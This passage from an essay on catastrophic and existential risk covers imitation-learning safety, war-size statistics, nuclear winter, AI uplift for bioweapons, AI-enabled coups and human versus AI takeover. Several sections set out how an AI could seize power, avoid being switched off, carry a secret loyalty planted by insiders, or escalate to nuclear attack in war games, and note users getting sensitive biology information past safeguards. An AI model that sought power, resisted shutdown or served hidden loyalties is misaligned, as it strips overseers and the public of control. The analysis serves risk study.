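Cohen and Hutter give a careful version of the claim about AI in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They consider a system that learns to predict what a human would do and then does it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had that control. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very bad imitation of a human, and training makes bad imitations less likely.

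The argument has some mathematical support. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) considers an imitator that starts with no knowledge and can ask a human demonstrator what to do. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability with the imitator acting instead has an upper bound. The imitator also needs to ask less and less often.

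The usual objection is that a very good imitator might contain a part with goals of its own. Predicting a person well may require deciding what to think about next, and a subroutine that makes those decisions would be aiming for accurate predictions. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that such a subroutine might try to take over the world to get more resources for its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computer before a prediction came out. The simplest model that fits its experience is that its choices affect only the computation, and a subroutine with that model has no reason to plan a takeover. This reply seems right for a system that only predicts, though it assumes the subroutine prefers the simpler model.

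The premise about control is weaker. No human has ever controlled all of humanity, but many have wanted far more power than they could get, and rivals usually stopped them. Nobody knows what a typical person would do with total power, so nobody knows what a faithful imitation of one would do either. The premise about extinction holds up better, because even a tyrant wants subjects and admirers and would probably keep people alive. But a permanent tyranny would still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose control over its future.

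The argument also doesn't cover the AI systems that people actually use. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is a kind of imitation, and then use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that score well. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original imitator. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty is not reliable. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator can't reliably predict what a human would do, so it gives some probability to strange behaviour. The system trained with reinforcement learning can then choose that behaviour with little penalty. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues think pure imitation is probably safe, but they don't extend that conclusion to current systems.

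### How war sizes are distributed

If past atrocities had reached a natural limit, the largest ones should be bunched just below it. Human height follows this pattern. The tallest man on record was 2.72 metres tall, many others have come close, and nobody expects to find a man ten times that height. Statisticians call this a thin-tailed distribution, because extreme values become rare so quickly that the largest seen so far is a good guide to what is possible.

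The sizes of wars are *heavy-tailed*, so extreme values become rare much more slowly than they do for human heights. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that Americans' heights were heavy-tailed but had the same average as now. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured people at random would see many tiny ones before a giant changed the average. Atrocities look similar, since Genghis Khan accounts for 90% of the thirteenth century's deaths from wars and atrocities in Cold Takes' estimates.

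The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is a power law. Above some minimum size *m*, the chance that a war kills at least *x* people is

*P(size ≥ x) = (x / m)^(−k)*

where *k* is the tail exponent. A smaller *k* means a heavier tail. To find what share of wars above a given size are at least ten times larger, we divide the chance of the larger size by the chance of the smaller one. The sizes cancel, leaving 10^(−*k*). If *k* is 0.5, this is one divided by the square root of ten, or 0.32. So about three in ten wars above any given size would be at least ten times larger, whether the given size is ten thousand deaths or ten million.

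The real exponent is close to that. Clauset, repeating an analysis he first published in 2018, used data on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. He estimates an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07, but his version of the formula uses *k* + 1 as the exponent, so *k* is about 0.53. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) used a much longer and less reliable list of 565 conflicts since the year 1, including civil wars and some dictatorships. Its estimate makes *k* about 0.67, a somewhat lighter tail.

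| Source of the exponent | Tail exponent *k* | Share of wars at least 10 times larger | Share at least 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.50 | 32% | 10% |
| Clauset | 0.53 | 30% | 9% |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 | 22% | 5% |

Many old death tolls are guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb tested how sensitive their fitted curve was to errors in the data. Replacing each toll with a random number between its lowest and highest estimates barely changed the exponent. They also deleted up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and the tail stayed very heavy in more than 99% of the trials. Clauset avoids the problem of unreliable old tolls because his data start in 1823.

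The power law cannot hold for wars of every size, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. The Second World War killed 16.6 million people in battle, and the world's population is now about 500 times that. If the power law did hold at every size, with Clauset's exponent, about 4% of wars larger than the Second World War would kill more people than exist. So the actual probability of a war exceeding a given death toll must fall below the power law as the toll approaches roughly eight billion, and reach zero there.

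Cirillo and Taleb capped a war's possible death toll at the world's population (7.2 billion in 2015). Without a cap, a power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, because ever-larger wars keep pulling it up. They stretched the scale so that the cap became infinity while smaller tolls hardly changed, fitted a heavy-tailed curve, and converted the result back. For conflicts that would have killed at least 145,000 people in a world of today's size, they estimated an average toll of about 37 million, compared with about 18 million for the recorded conflicts. The historical record therefore probably understates how deadly such conflicts are on average.

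By their count, no conflict has killed more than 19% of the people alive at the time. That figure, for China's Three Kingdoms period, looks too high, since Cold Takes' table implies a toll roughly a tenth as large for the same wars. Either way, the worst recorded conflict fell far short of killing everyone.

These numbers do not prove that a far larger war is possible. So few wars are near the top of the curve that a limit just above the Second World War would be almost undetectable in the data. But nothing in the data suggests such a limit, so anyone who believes in one needs another reason.

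One possible reason is that war has changed since 1945. Clauset tested this by simulating histories in which the risk never changes, and about 62% of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the decades after 1940. He calculated that the peace would have to last about another century to be good statistical evidence of a change. HumanProgress' *A New Entry in the Decline of War Debate* presents a paper with a different result. After including civil wars and dividing deaths by world population, its researchers could reject the idea that nothing had changed. Dividing by population makes the decline look larger, and Clauset objects that war deaths do not simply grow in proportion to population. But even if the critics are right that large wars have become less likely, the exponents they found for war sizes before and after the Second World War are almost the same, so a war that did become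 large could still become enormous.

Clauset has also calculated how long it would take for a war with a billion battle deaths to occur if the pattern of the last two centuries continued. The median was 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of such a war within 400 years. In *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, published in Nautilus, he warned against treating this as a prediction. The calculation assumes that a pattern estimated from 180 years of data will hold for thousands more, despite unforeseeable changes in technology.

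### What existing weapons could do

No war has involved more than two nuclear explosions. The United States and Russia each have thousands of warheads, so we have to estimate the worst that people could do now from models of a war that has never happened.

In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fisheries scientists led from Rutgers University estimated how many people would starve after such a war. In their largest scenario, 4,400 warheads explode over cities in the United States, Russia and several other countries. The explosions kill 360 million people directly, and the burning cities send 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The soot blocks sunlight for years because it is above the rain that would normally wash it out within weeks.

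The team put the resulting cold and darkness into models of the main staple crops and ocean fish. Three to four years after the war, the world's crops produced about 90% fewer calories. To estimate deaths, the team assumed that countries stop trading food, use half of their animals' grain to feed people, and give as many people as possible just enough food to survive. At the end of the second year, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model had no food. That is about 80 times White's figure for the Second World War.

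Even this would probably not cause human extinction. Australia, for example, could still grow enough wheat to feed its people, though it might face huge numbers of refugees.

The scenario is close to a worst case. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, suggests that a plausible large war would involve 2,000 warheads. The review committee thought countries were more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. It also emphasised how little anyone knows about the fires. Modern buildings burn differently from the wooden cities of the 1940s, and it is unclear how well rubble burns or how high the smoke would rise.

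The soot matters most, because scientists largely agree that the climate would cool severely if enough of it reached the stratosphere, but they disagree about whether it would get there. The main dispute is about a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty weapons of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups' models of it. Scientists from Rutgers, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research found that the war would cause a global nuclear winter. Scientists at Los Alamos, one of the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, found much smaller effects. The groups made different assumptions about how much soot the cities would produce and what kind of fire would follow.

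In a firestorm, many fires merge and the rising heat carries smoke very high. Less smoke gets that far if the fires spread along a front instead. The Los Alamos study, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, assumed dry smoke plumes. Later simulations raised a problem with that assumption, because when moist air rises, its water condenses and releases heat, which lifts the smoke much further. This seems a serious flaw, but it matters only if firestorms form. The study also covered only a hundred small weapons, so we can't tell from it what thousands of larger ones would do.

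Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have usually found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have usually doubted it. Ross mostly sympathises with the university scientists. Some university scientists hope their results will discourage a first strike, and the laboratories benefit from spending on weapons, so both sides have reasons to prefer their own answer. A United Nations panel is due to report on the question in 2027.

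People can already do more harm than any on record, even if the soot from a nuclear war never reaches the stratosphere. If direct deaths fell in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 warheads would kill about 160 million people, more than twice the toll of the Second World War. The number would be lower if most were aimed at missile silos and higher if most hit the largest cities. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon put deaths from explosions in populated areas in the hundreds of millions in the announcement of his October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). He thought environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people, but that those deaths were much harder to predict. Some of that breakdown could happen without a change in the climate. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange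 could disrupt food, water and power far from any explosion.

So people could now do far more harm than the worst atrocity on record did. History is also weaker evidence about whether people would cause a global catastrophe, because for most of it nobody could. Genghis Khan could not have killed everyone even if he had wanted to. Nobody could start a war that might kill billions until the middle of the twentieth century, and only a few dozen leaders have had that power since. It is encouraging that none of them has used it, but they are a small sample.

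### What has held harm down

If the weapons exist and nobody has used them on this scale, something has been holding people back. Several restraints have helped, and capable AI would affect each differently.

Large-scale killing has always needed many people to do jobs like driving the trains, guarding the prisoners and keeping the lists. This didn't prevent the Holocaust. The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, for example, mostly did what their officers asked. But they were killing people whom their government had taught them to regard as enemies. A leader who wanted to kill everyone would have to recruit helpers whose own children were among the victims. The need for helpers therefore protects humanity as a whole much better than it protects a minority. AI would weaken this protection, because armed drones and automated surveillance could do work that now takes thousands of people. That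 would also help anyone trying to seize power.

Sometimes someone in the chain of command refuses. In March 1945 Hitler ordered Germany's own factories, bridges and railways destroyed, but his minister Albert Speer and many local officials quietly disobeyed. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and a senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.

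AI might weaken this restraint or strengthen it. Developers already train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a model that refused an illegal order could act as a check, as Arkhipov did. But whoever controls the training can also train a model to obey. Copies of one model are also much more alike than the 500 policemen from Hamburg were, so if one copy obeys an order, the others probably will too.

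Most rulers have also needed living subjects to farm, fight and pay taxes. According to a well-known story, some Mongol nobles wanted to clear northern China of its people and turn the land into pasture, but the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded Genghis Khan's successor that he would gain more by taxing them. Capable AI would probably weaken this restraint more than any other. A ruler whose machines grew the food, made the weapons and fought the wars would lose little by letting most of the population die, though he might still want some people around to admire him.

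Self-preservation has worked well as a deterrent against using nuclear and chemical weapons. Germany made thousands of tonnes of nerve gas in the Second World War but never used it on the battlefield, probably in part because Hitler feared that the Allies would reply in kind. Nuclear winter would give countries another reason not to attack, because even one that destroyed its enemy without being hit might starve afterwards. Ross reports that some scientists call this "self-assured destruction". Self-preservation deters only those who want to live, so it has always been weak against fanatics and rulers who expect to die anyway. People who direct an AI would still fear for their own lives. An AI system acting on its own goals would have less to fear from famine or disease, because software does not eat or breathe. But it would need electricity and working hardware, and as long as people supply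 these, killing people would endanger the system too.

Many people who wanted to do more harm lacked the skill or ran out of time. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it had used a harmless vaccine strain and killed nobody. In the Holocaust, time was a more important limit than skill. At the Wannsee Conference in January 1942, German officials discussed a list of about 11 million Jews, including those in Britain and neutral Spain. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million before Allied armies stopped them. AI would weaken both limits if it gave attackers expert help and let them act faster than anyone could respond. It could also help defenders make vaccines or detect an attack early, so the effect depends on who gets capable systems first and what they use them for.

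### What survivors cannot see

Another reason to be careful with the historical record is that nobody would be here to study a catastrophe that had killed everyone. Historians will therefore always find that humanity has survived so far, however likely extinction was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this problem the "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

Suppose the chance that nuclear weapons would have killed everyone by now was either 1% or 50%, and that we initially thought both equally likely. Humanity had a 99% chance of surviving in the safer world and a 50% chance in the more dangerous one, so our survival seems to favor the safer world by about two to one. Some philosophers object that survivors would see the same history in either world, and conclude that our survival is no evidence about which one we are in. Others reply that we were less likely to be here at all if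 the world was dangerous, so the two-to-one odds are right. The dispute is unsettled, but on either view survival is at most weak evidence of safety.

The bias is much smaller for catastrophes that leave most people alive. A nuclear war that killed 100 million people would have left billions of witnesses, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is some evidence that the yearly risk has been low. Everyone also survived the false alarms of the Cold War, so historians can study how often the outcome depended on the judgement of someone like Petrov.

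## Malicious people with capable AI

Many people who doubt that an AI would ever turn against humanity still expect malicious people to use AI to do enormous harm. On this view, AI is dangerous mainly because it could give malicious people skills they lack.

### People as the larger danger

In *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans* (2023), Cerf and Waytz asked whether people or AI caused more of the harms that recent open letters had blamed on AI. Cerf is a neuroscientist who studies nuclear decisions, and Waytz is a professor of management. They cited a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, which found that false stories spread faster than true ones because of people, not bots. Another study blamed human error for 95% of security breaches. In war games, senior leaders were alarmingly ready to start catastrophic attacks, while AI chose better than people in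 nearly all the scenarios Cerf and Waytz explored. They thought machines should be judged by whether they do better than people, not by whether they are perfect.

Cerf and Waytz accept that AI could become an imminent danger, and they do not claim there is a limit to the harm it could do. But they mostly compare harm done so far, which is a poor guide to a new technology. In July 1945, the same comparison would have shown rifles to be far more dangerous than atomic bombs, which had not yet been used in war.

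Of Cerf and Waytz's premises, the one about hacking is the most outdated. They wrote in 2023 that most high-profile hacks did not involve AI, but only two years later hackers used Anthropic's AI to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that, without safeguards, people could misuse its newest model to cause serious damage. However, Cerf and Waytz were right that AI would also help defenders, since the same models have helped secure critically important software.

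The premise about nuclear decisions also looks weaker. In 2024, researchers led by Juan-Pablo Rivera had five language models play the leaders of rival countries, and all five tended to escalate, in rare cases as far as a nuclear attack. The Twitter data end in 2017, before anyone could produce convincing text cheaply by machine, so they are weak evidence about misinformation now.

Franzen reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, when most of this was already known. He fears AI systems that other people have "misused, trained, and sent off on destructive missions", so he supports international cooperation on AI security. The word "trained" complicates his position, because someone who trains a system to seek human deaths has made a malicious AI, which might keep pursuing that goal after its maker is dead or in prison. So even if all the malice starts with people, we still have to worry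 about the goals of AI systems.

### How capability and malice multiply

Suppose that *N* people have the means to attempt a catastrophic attack, and that each of them does so in a given year with probability *p*. One person refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If they all decide independently, everyone refrains with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attack is

*P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

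The table uses a *p* of 1 in 100,000.

| People with the means (*N*) | Expected attacks per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The people in the last row are no more malicious than those in the first, so the whole increase comes from the spread of capability. Still, the chance would be zero in every row if *p* were zero. Halving *p* halves the risk with a thousand people, but with a million it still leaves a 99.3% chance of an attack. To bring that chance back to 1%, *p* would have to fall a thousandfold.

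Bostrom made a similar argument, without the formula, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Most people would never build one, but in any large population a few would, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, and they would probably destroy many cities. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Some of the motives he lists, such as extortion, are not strictly malicious.

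He adds that a weapon that is harder to make can be just as dangerous to civilisation if each use does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, one successful group would be enough to devastate civilisation.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last if any attack ended it. The time by which it has a 50% chance of having ended is

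*T ≈ 0.7 / (N × p)*

which gives about 70 years for the first row of the table. Sotos, a physician, found that about 180,000 people had written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He thought a few new inventions could give 10,000 people the means to end civilisation. Even if each of them did so with a yearly probability of only one in ten million, there would be a 1% chance of the end within ten years.

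These are illustrations more than forecasts, because nobody has measured *p*. Sotos includes folly and ineptitude in *p* as well as hatred, and he assumes that every attempt succeeds. To allow for failure, we can multiply *p* by *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds. AI could raise the risk by increasing *N* or *s*, even if nobody's motives changed. Better vaccines and earlier detection would lower *s*.

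The assumption that people act independently is also doubtful. A war, an online movement or a widely reported attack could push many people towards violence at once. Suppose *p* still averages 1 in 100,000, but is zero in nine years out of ten and 1 in 10,000 in the tenth. With a million capable people, the average yearly chance of an attack falls from near certainty to 10%. But there would be roughly 100 attacks in the bad year, which might overwhelm defences that could cope with one. Sotos claims that variation in *p* always shortens a civilisation's expected survival. That is true if some people are more dangerous than others, but variation lengthens expected survival when its causes affect everyone at once.

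The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his reply to Bostrom, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He is right to ask for one, but very rare attacks would produce almost no data until one succeeded, so the lack of a trend is weaker evidence against a growing danger from germs than from guns.

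Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, went further and argued that a superintelligence would add little to the danger from people. If each of 3,000 biologists had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, civilisation would have a 50% chance of lasting 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance would shorten that by 28 days. But almost everyone who worries about superintelligence expects it to be much more dangerous than that. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation, which he equates to another 50,000 biologists, and replies that we are likely to have that many dangerous biologists first. If there are still only 3,000 when it arrives, the 231 years fall to about 13 by his formula.

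Sotos observes that Stalin could not have killed a million people if he had lived in Switzerland, because he needed the Soviet security apparatus to do it. Tighter controls on laboratories, weapons and power grids would therefore hinder both a malicious person and a hostile AI.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had a *p* close to 1 and a very low *s*. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that an apocalyptic war was coming and that his followers would survive it. The cult had thousands of members in Japan, a lot of money, and several recruits with advanced scientific training. Bostrom notes that it sought both nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

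Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack failed, but its chemical attacks were deadly. The cult's members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. Even then the motives were mixed, because the cult expected a police raid and apparently hoped the subway attack would disrupt it.

A knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes. But advice alone might not have given its members the practical skill they lacked, and Asahara might not have let them follow it. Researchers have since tried to measure how much AI advice helps people with little training.

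### How much AI helps attackers

Most of this research is about biology, and early trials found little effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet in planning a biological threat, too small to rule out chance. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, found no significant difference in quality between attack plans made with and without AI.

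Models then improved quickly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

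But an attacker also has to do the laboratory work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with this work in a study of 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

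Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

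The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also tested models that are now well over a year old. Still, the gap between Zhang's result and this one is large, and lack of manual skill is the obvious explanation. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study at Los Alamos, also found that untrained people were usually limited more by skill than by knowledge.

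Later results are mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A 2024 trial with Anthropic's Claude 3 found no significant benefit, but participants in a later trial scored about 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a November trial that tested whether Reflection's model helped novices more than a rival model did in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. This is only weakly reassuring because the sample was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

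Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) gives a less reassuring assessment of a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but was not certain. It also found that the model was better at hacking overall than any it had released before.

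The difficulty of laboratory work protects us mainly from novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can now do some design work themselves, and that experts can use them to test many more designs than before. An expert already has the manual skill that Hong's participants lacked. There are far fewer experts than novices, so *N* is small, but each expert's attempt is much more likely to succeed. If laboratories become more automated, the protection against novices will also weaken.

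Motive is the other barrier, since very few people want everyone dead. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts dangerous people by whether they want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, start an apocalyptic war, or cause human extinction. Deliberate extinction is less likely because the last aim is rare, but any of the four could lead to millions of deaths. An attacker who releases a contagious disease also cannot control how far it spreads, so it could kill far more people than they intended.

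The obstacles are separate, so removing one leaves the others in place. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That guess seems reasonable, though a doubling would still matter a great deal for an outbreak that could kill millions.

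### One model with two levels of access

In November 2026, Anthropic tried to account for differences between users by releasing one model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want the model for beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

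The underlying capability is the same in both, so Anthropic is treating the user's intent as the variable. It is trying to keep *N* small for the dangerous abilities and to give them only to people with a low *p*. Anthropic can't observe intent directly, but it can check who an applicant is and where they work. That would stop most strangers, though it might not stop a malicious employee of a respectable laboratory.

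The safeguards also block honest users. When Anthropic first divided its model this way in June 2026, it sent flagged questions from Fable to a weaker model and admitted that some of those questions would be harmless. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that by August the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes. It still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

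Vetting users only works if dangerous people can't get an equally capable model elsewhere. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then remove the model's safeguards and run it without being vetted. Vetting also doesn't stop a model from causing harm that its user doesn't want.

### Seizing power

Someone who wants to rule the world, unlike someone who wants to destroy it, needs other people's obedience, but AI could remove that need.

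In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might use capable AI to take control of a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. People inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, then sell it to the government and the army. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and gain an overwhelming advantage in strategy, hacking and weapons design.

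The plotters need not be malicious. They might want wealth or glory, or believe they would govern better than anyone else. But their regime could last much longer than earlier dictatorships, since an AI army would not mutiny and automated surveillance could find opponents early, and a worldwide regime might never end.

Restricting access to dangerous capabilities reduces the risk of terrorism, which grows as more people get them, but it can increase the risk of a coup, which grows when a few people have capabilities that nobody else can match. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest sharing the strongest systems among several institutions that can check one another, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and training them to refuse to help with a coup. Sharing access with several vetted institutions would help with both problems, though each additional institution is another place from which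 a model could leak.

### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Davidson has also compared a human takeover with an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes. The comparison appears in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), a rough research note with a tentative conclusion.

Davidson begins by comparing an average person with an average AI system. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, and people still often profit from both. Developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. Davidson therefore expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He admits that this could change, because developers increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward success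 rather than kindness.

But an average person does not seize power, and perhaps an average AI would not either, so we have to compare the people who would seize power with the AI systems that would. Both look worse in this comparison, and the AI systems may look worse by more, because we know much less about what an AI's values will be.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose we score values so that higher is better, and people's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We expect an AI to score 1, but we are less sure of its score, so its bell curve has a standard deviation of 2. Suppose any person or AI with a score below −1 would seize power. A person and an AI would then each have about a 16% chance of scoring that low. But the people who seized power would average −1.5 and the AIs −2.1, even though we expected the AI to have better values.

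Davidson then gives reasons to think this picture is too pessimistic about AI. Whether a system seizes power depends largely on whether it accepts human control and respects rules, and only partly on whether its long-term goals are good. An AI that wants people to flourish might still take over because it thinks it could help them flourish better than they could on their own. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept control, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad. Davidson also expects AI systems to care about things that people would recognise, because these systems learn human concepts.

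Human usurpers might also be worse than those in the example. People vary greatly in kindness, and many who try to seize total power probably have the cruel and self-centred traits of the worst dictators. If the human scores in the example also had a standard deviation of 2, the people who seized power would average −2.3, slightly worse than the AIs. Davidson also thinks people are more likely than AI systems to do evil out of sadism or revenge. However, many cruel people hurt others to get something, and a ruler with absolute power and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from it.

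Finally, Davidson expects an AI that could take over the world to be clever enough to avoid disastrous mistakes. This is a weaker reason to prefer AI, because a human ruler could follow an AI's advice. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

The argument about selection seems right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the starting estimate of AI values. Davidson bases that estimate partly on how pleasantly current models behave, and a system can behave pleasantly without having goals that would be safe if it ruled. Human and AI takeover may also differ most in whether anyone survives, because even a tyrant would want people to rule and an AI might not. A human takeover could therefore be better on average and still include the cruellest possible outcomes.

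Davidson compares how bad the two takeovers would be, not how likely they are, and the same work could make both less likely. For example, an audit that looks for a hidden loyalty to a company's chief executive might also find a goal that nobody intended. Davidson also suggests training AI systems to program in simulated companies with colleagues and customers, rather than having them solve tasks alone for an automatic score. Developers could sometimes grade how the systems treat these colleagues and customers. He thinks a system trained this way would be less likely to seize power, and more likely to treat people well if it did.

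## How a capable AI could cause catastrophe without ill will

Davidson's comparison assumes that an AI system might try to take over, but the system would not have to be cruel to do so. The usual argument for expecting such an attempt has four premises:

- A system can be very intelligent and have almost any goal.
- Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve once someone has switched the system off.
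- Training can give a system goals that its developers did not intend.
- A capable enough system could get its way even if people tried to stop it.

If all four are true, an AI with a dull, harmless-sounding goal could have both a reason to take control from people and the means to do it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question. They add that a capable AI need not seek power.

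The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a longer version of the argument in 2021. The first of its six steps is that people will be able to build such systems by 2070, and the last is that losing control of them would be an existential catastrophe. He gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier steps were true, and these multiply to about 5%. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that he later put the overall probability above 10%.

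### Intelligence does not fix goals

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the *orthogonality thesis* and compared intelligence and goals to the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis does not restrict its position on the other.

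Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. On that definition the thesis is hard to deny, because skill at achieving goals does not determine which goals you have. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares normally about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. That preference may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner and use that skill to move his dentist's appointments to Tuesdays.

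So Franzen cannot rely on intelligence alone to make an AI value humanity. But the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom said in a note that it doesn't imply that any particular goal is easy to build. Some writers go further and treat an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which would be compatible with human survival. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that human intentions, training methods and training data will constrain the goals of real systems. This seems clearly right, so orthogonality alone is no reason to expect a bad goal.

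The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a different objection in 2021. They accept the thesis for skill at planning, but argue that an AI would need a richer kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, one that includes the ability to reflect on and change its goals. Such a system would look for rational and ethical coherence, and might well give up an absurd goal. On their view, the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in the narrow sense of planning skill to show that a system could have any goal, and in the richer sense to show that it would be dangerous.

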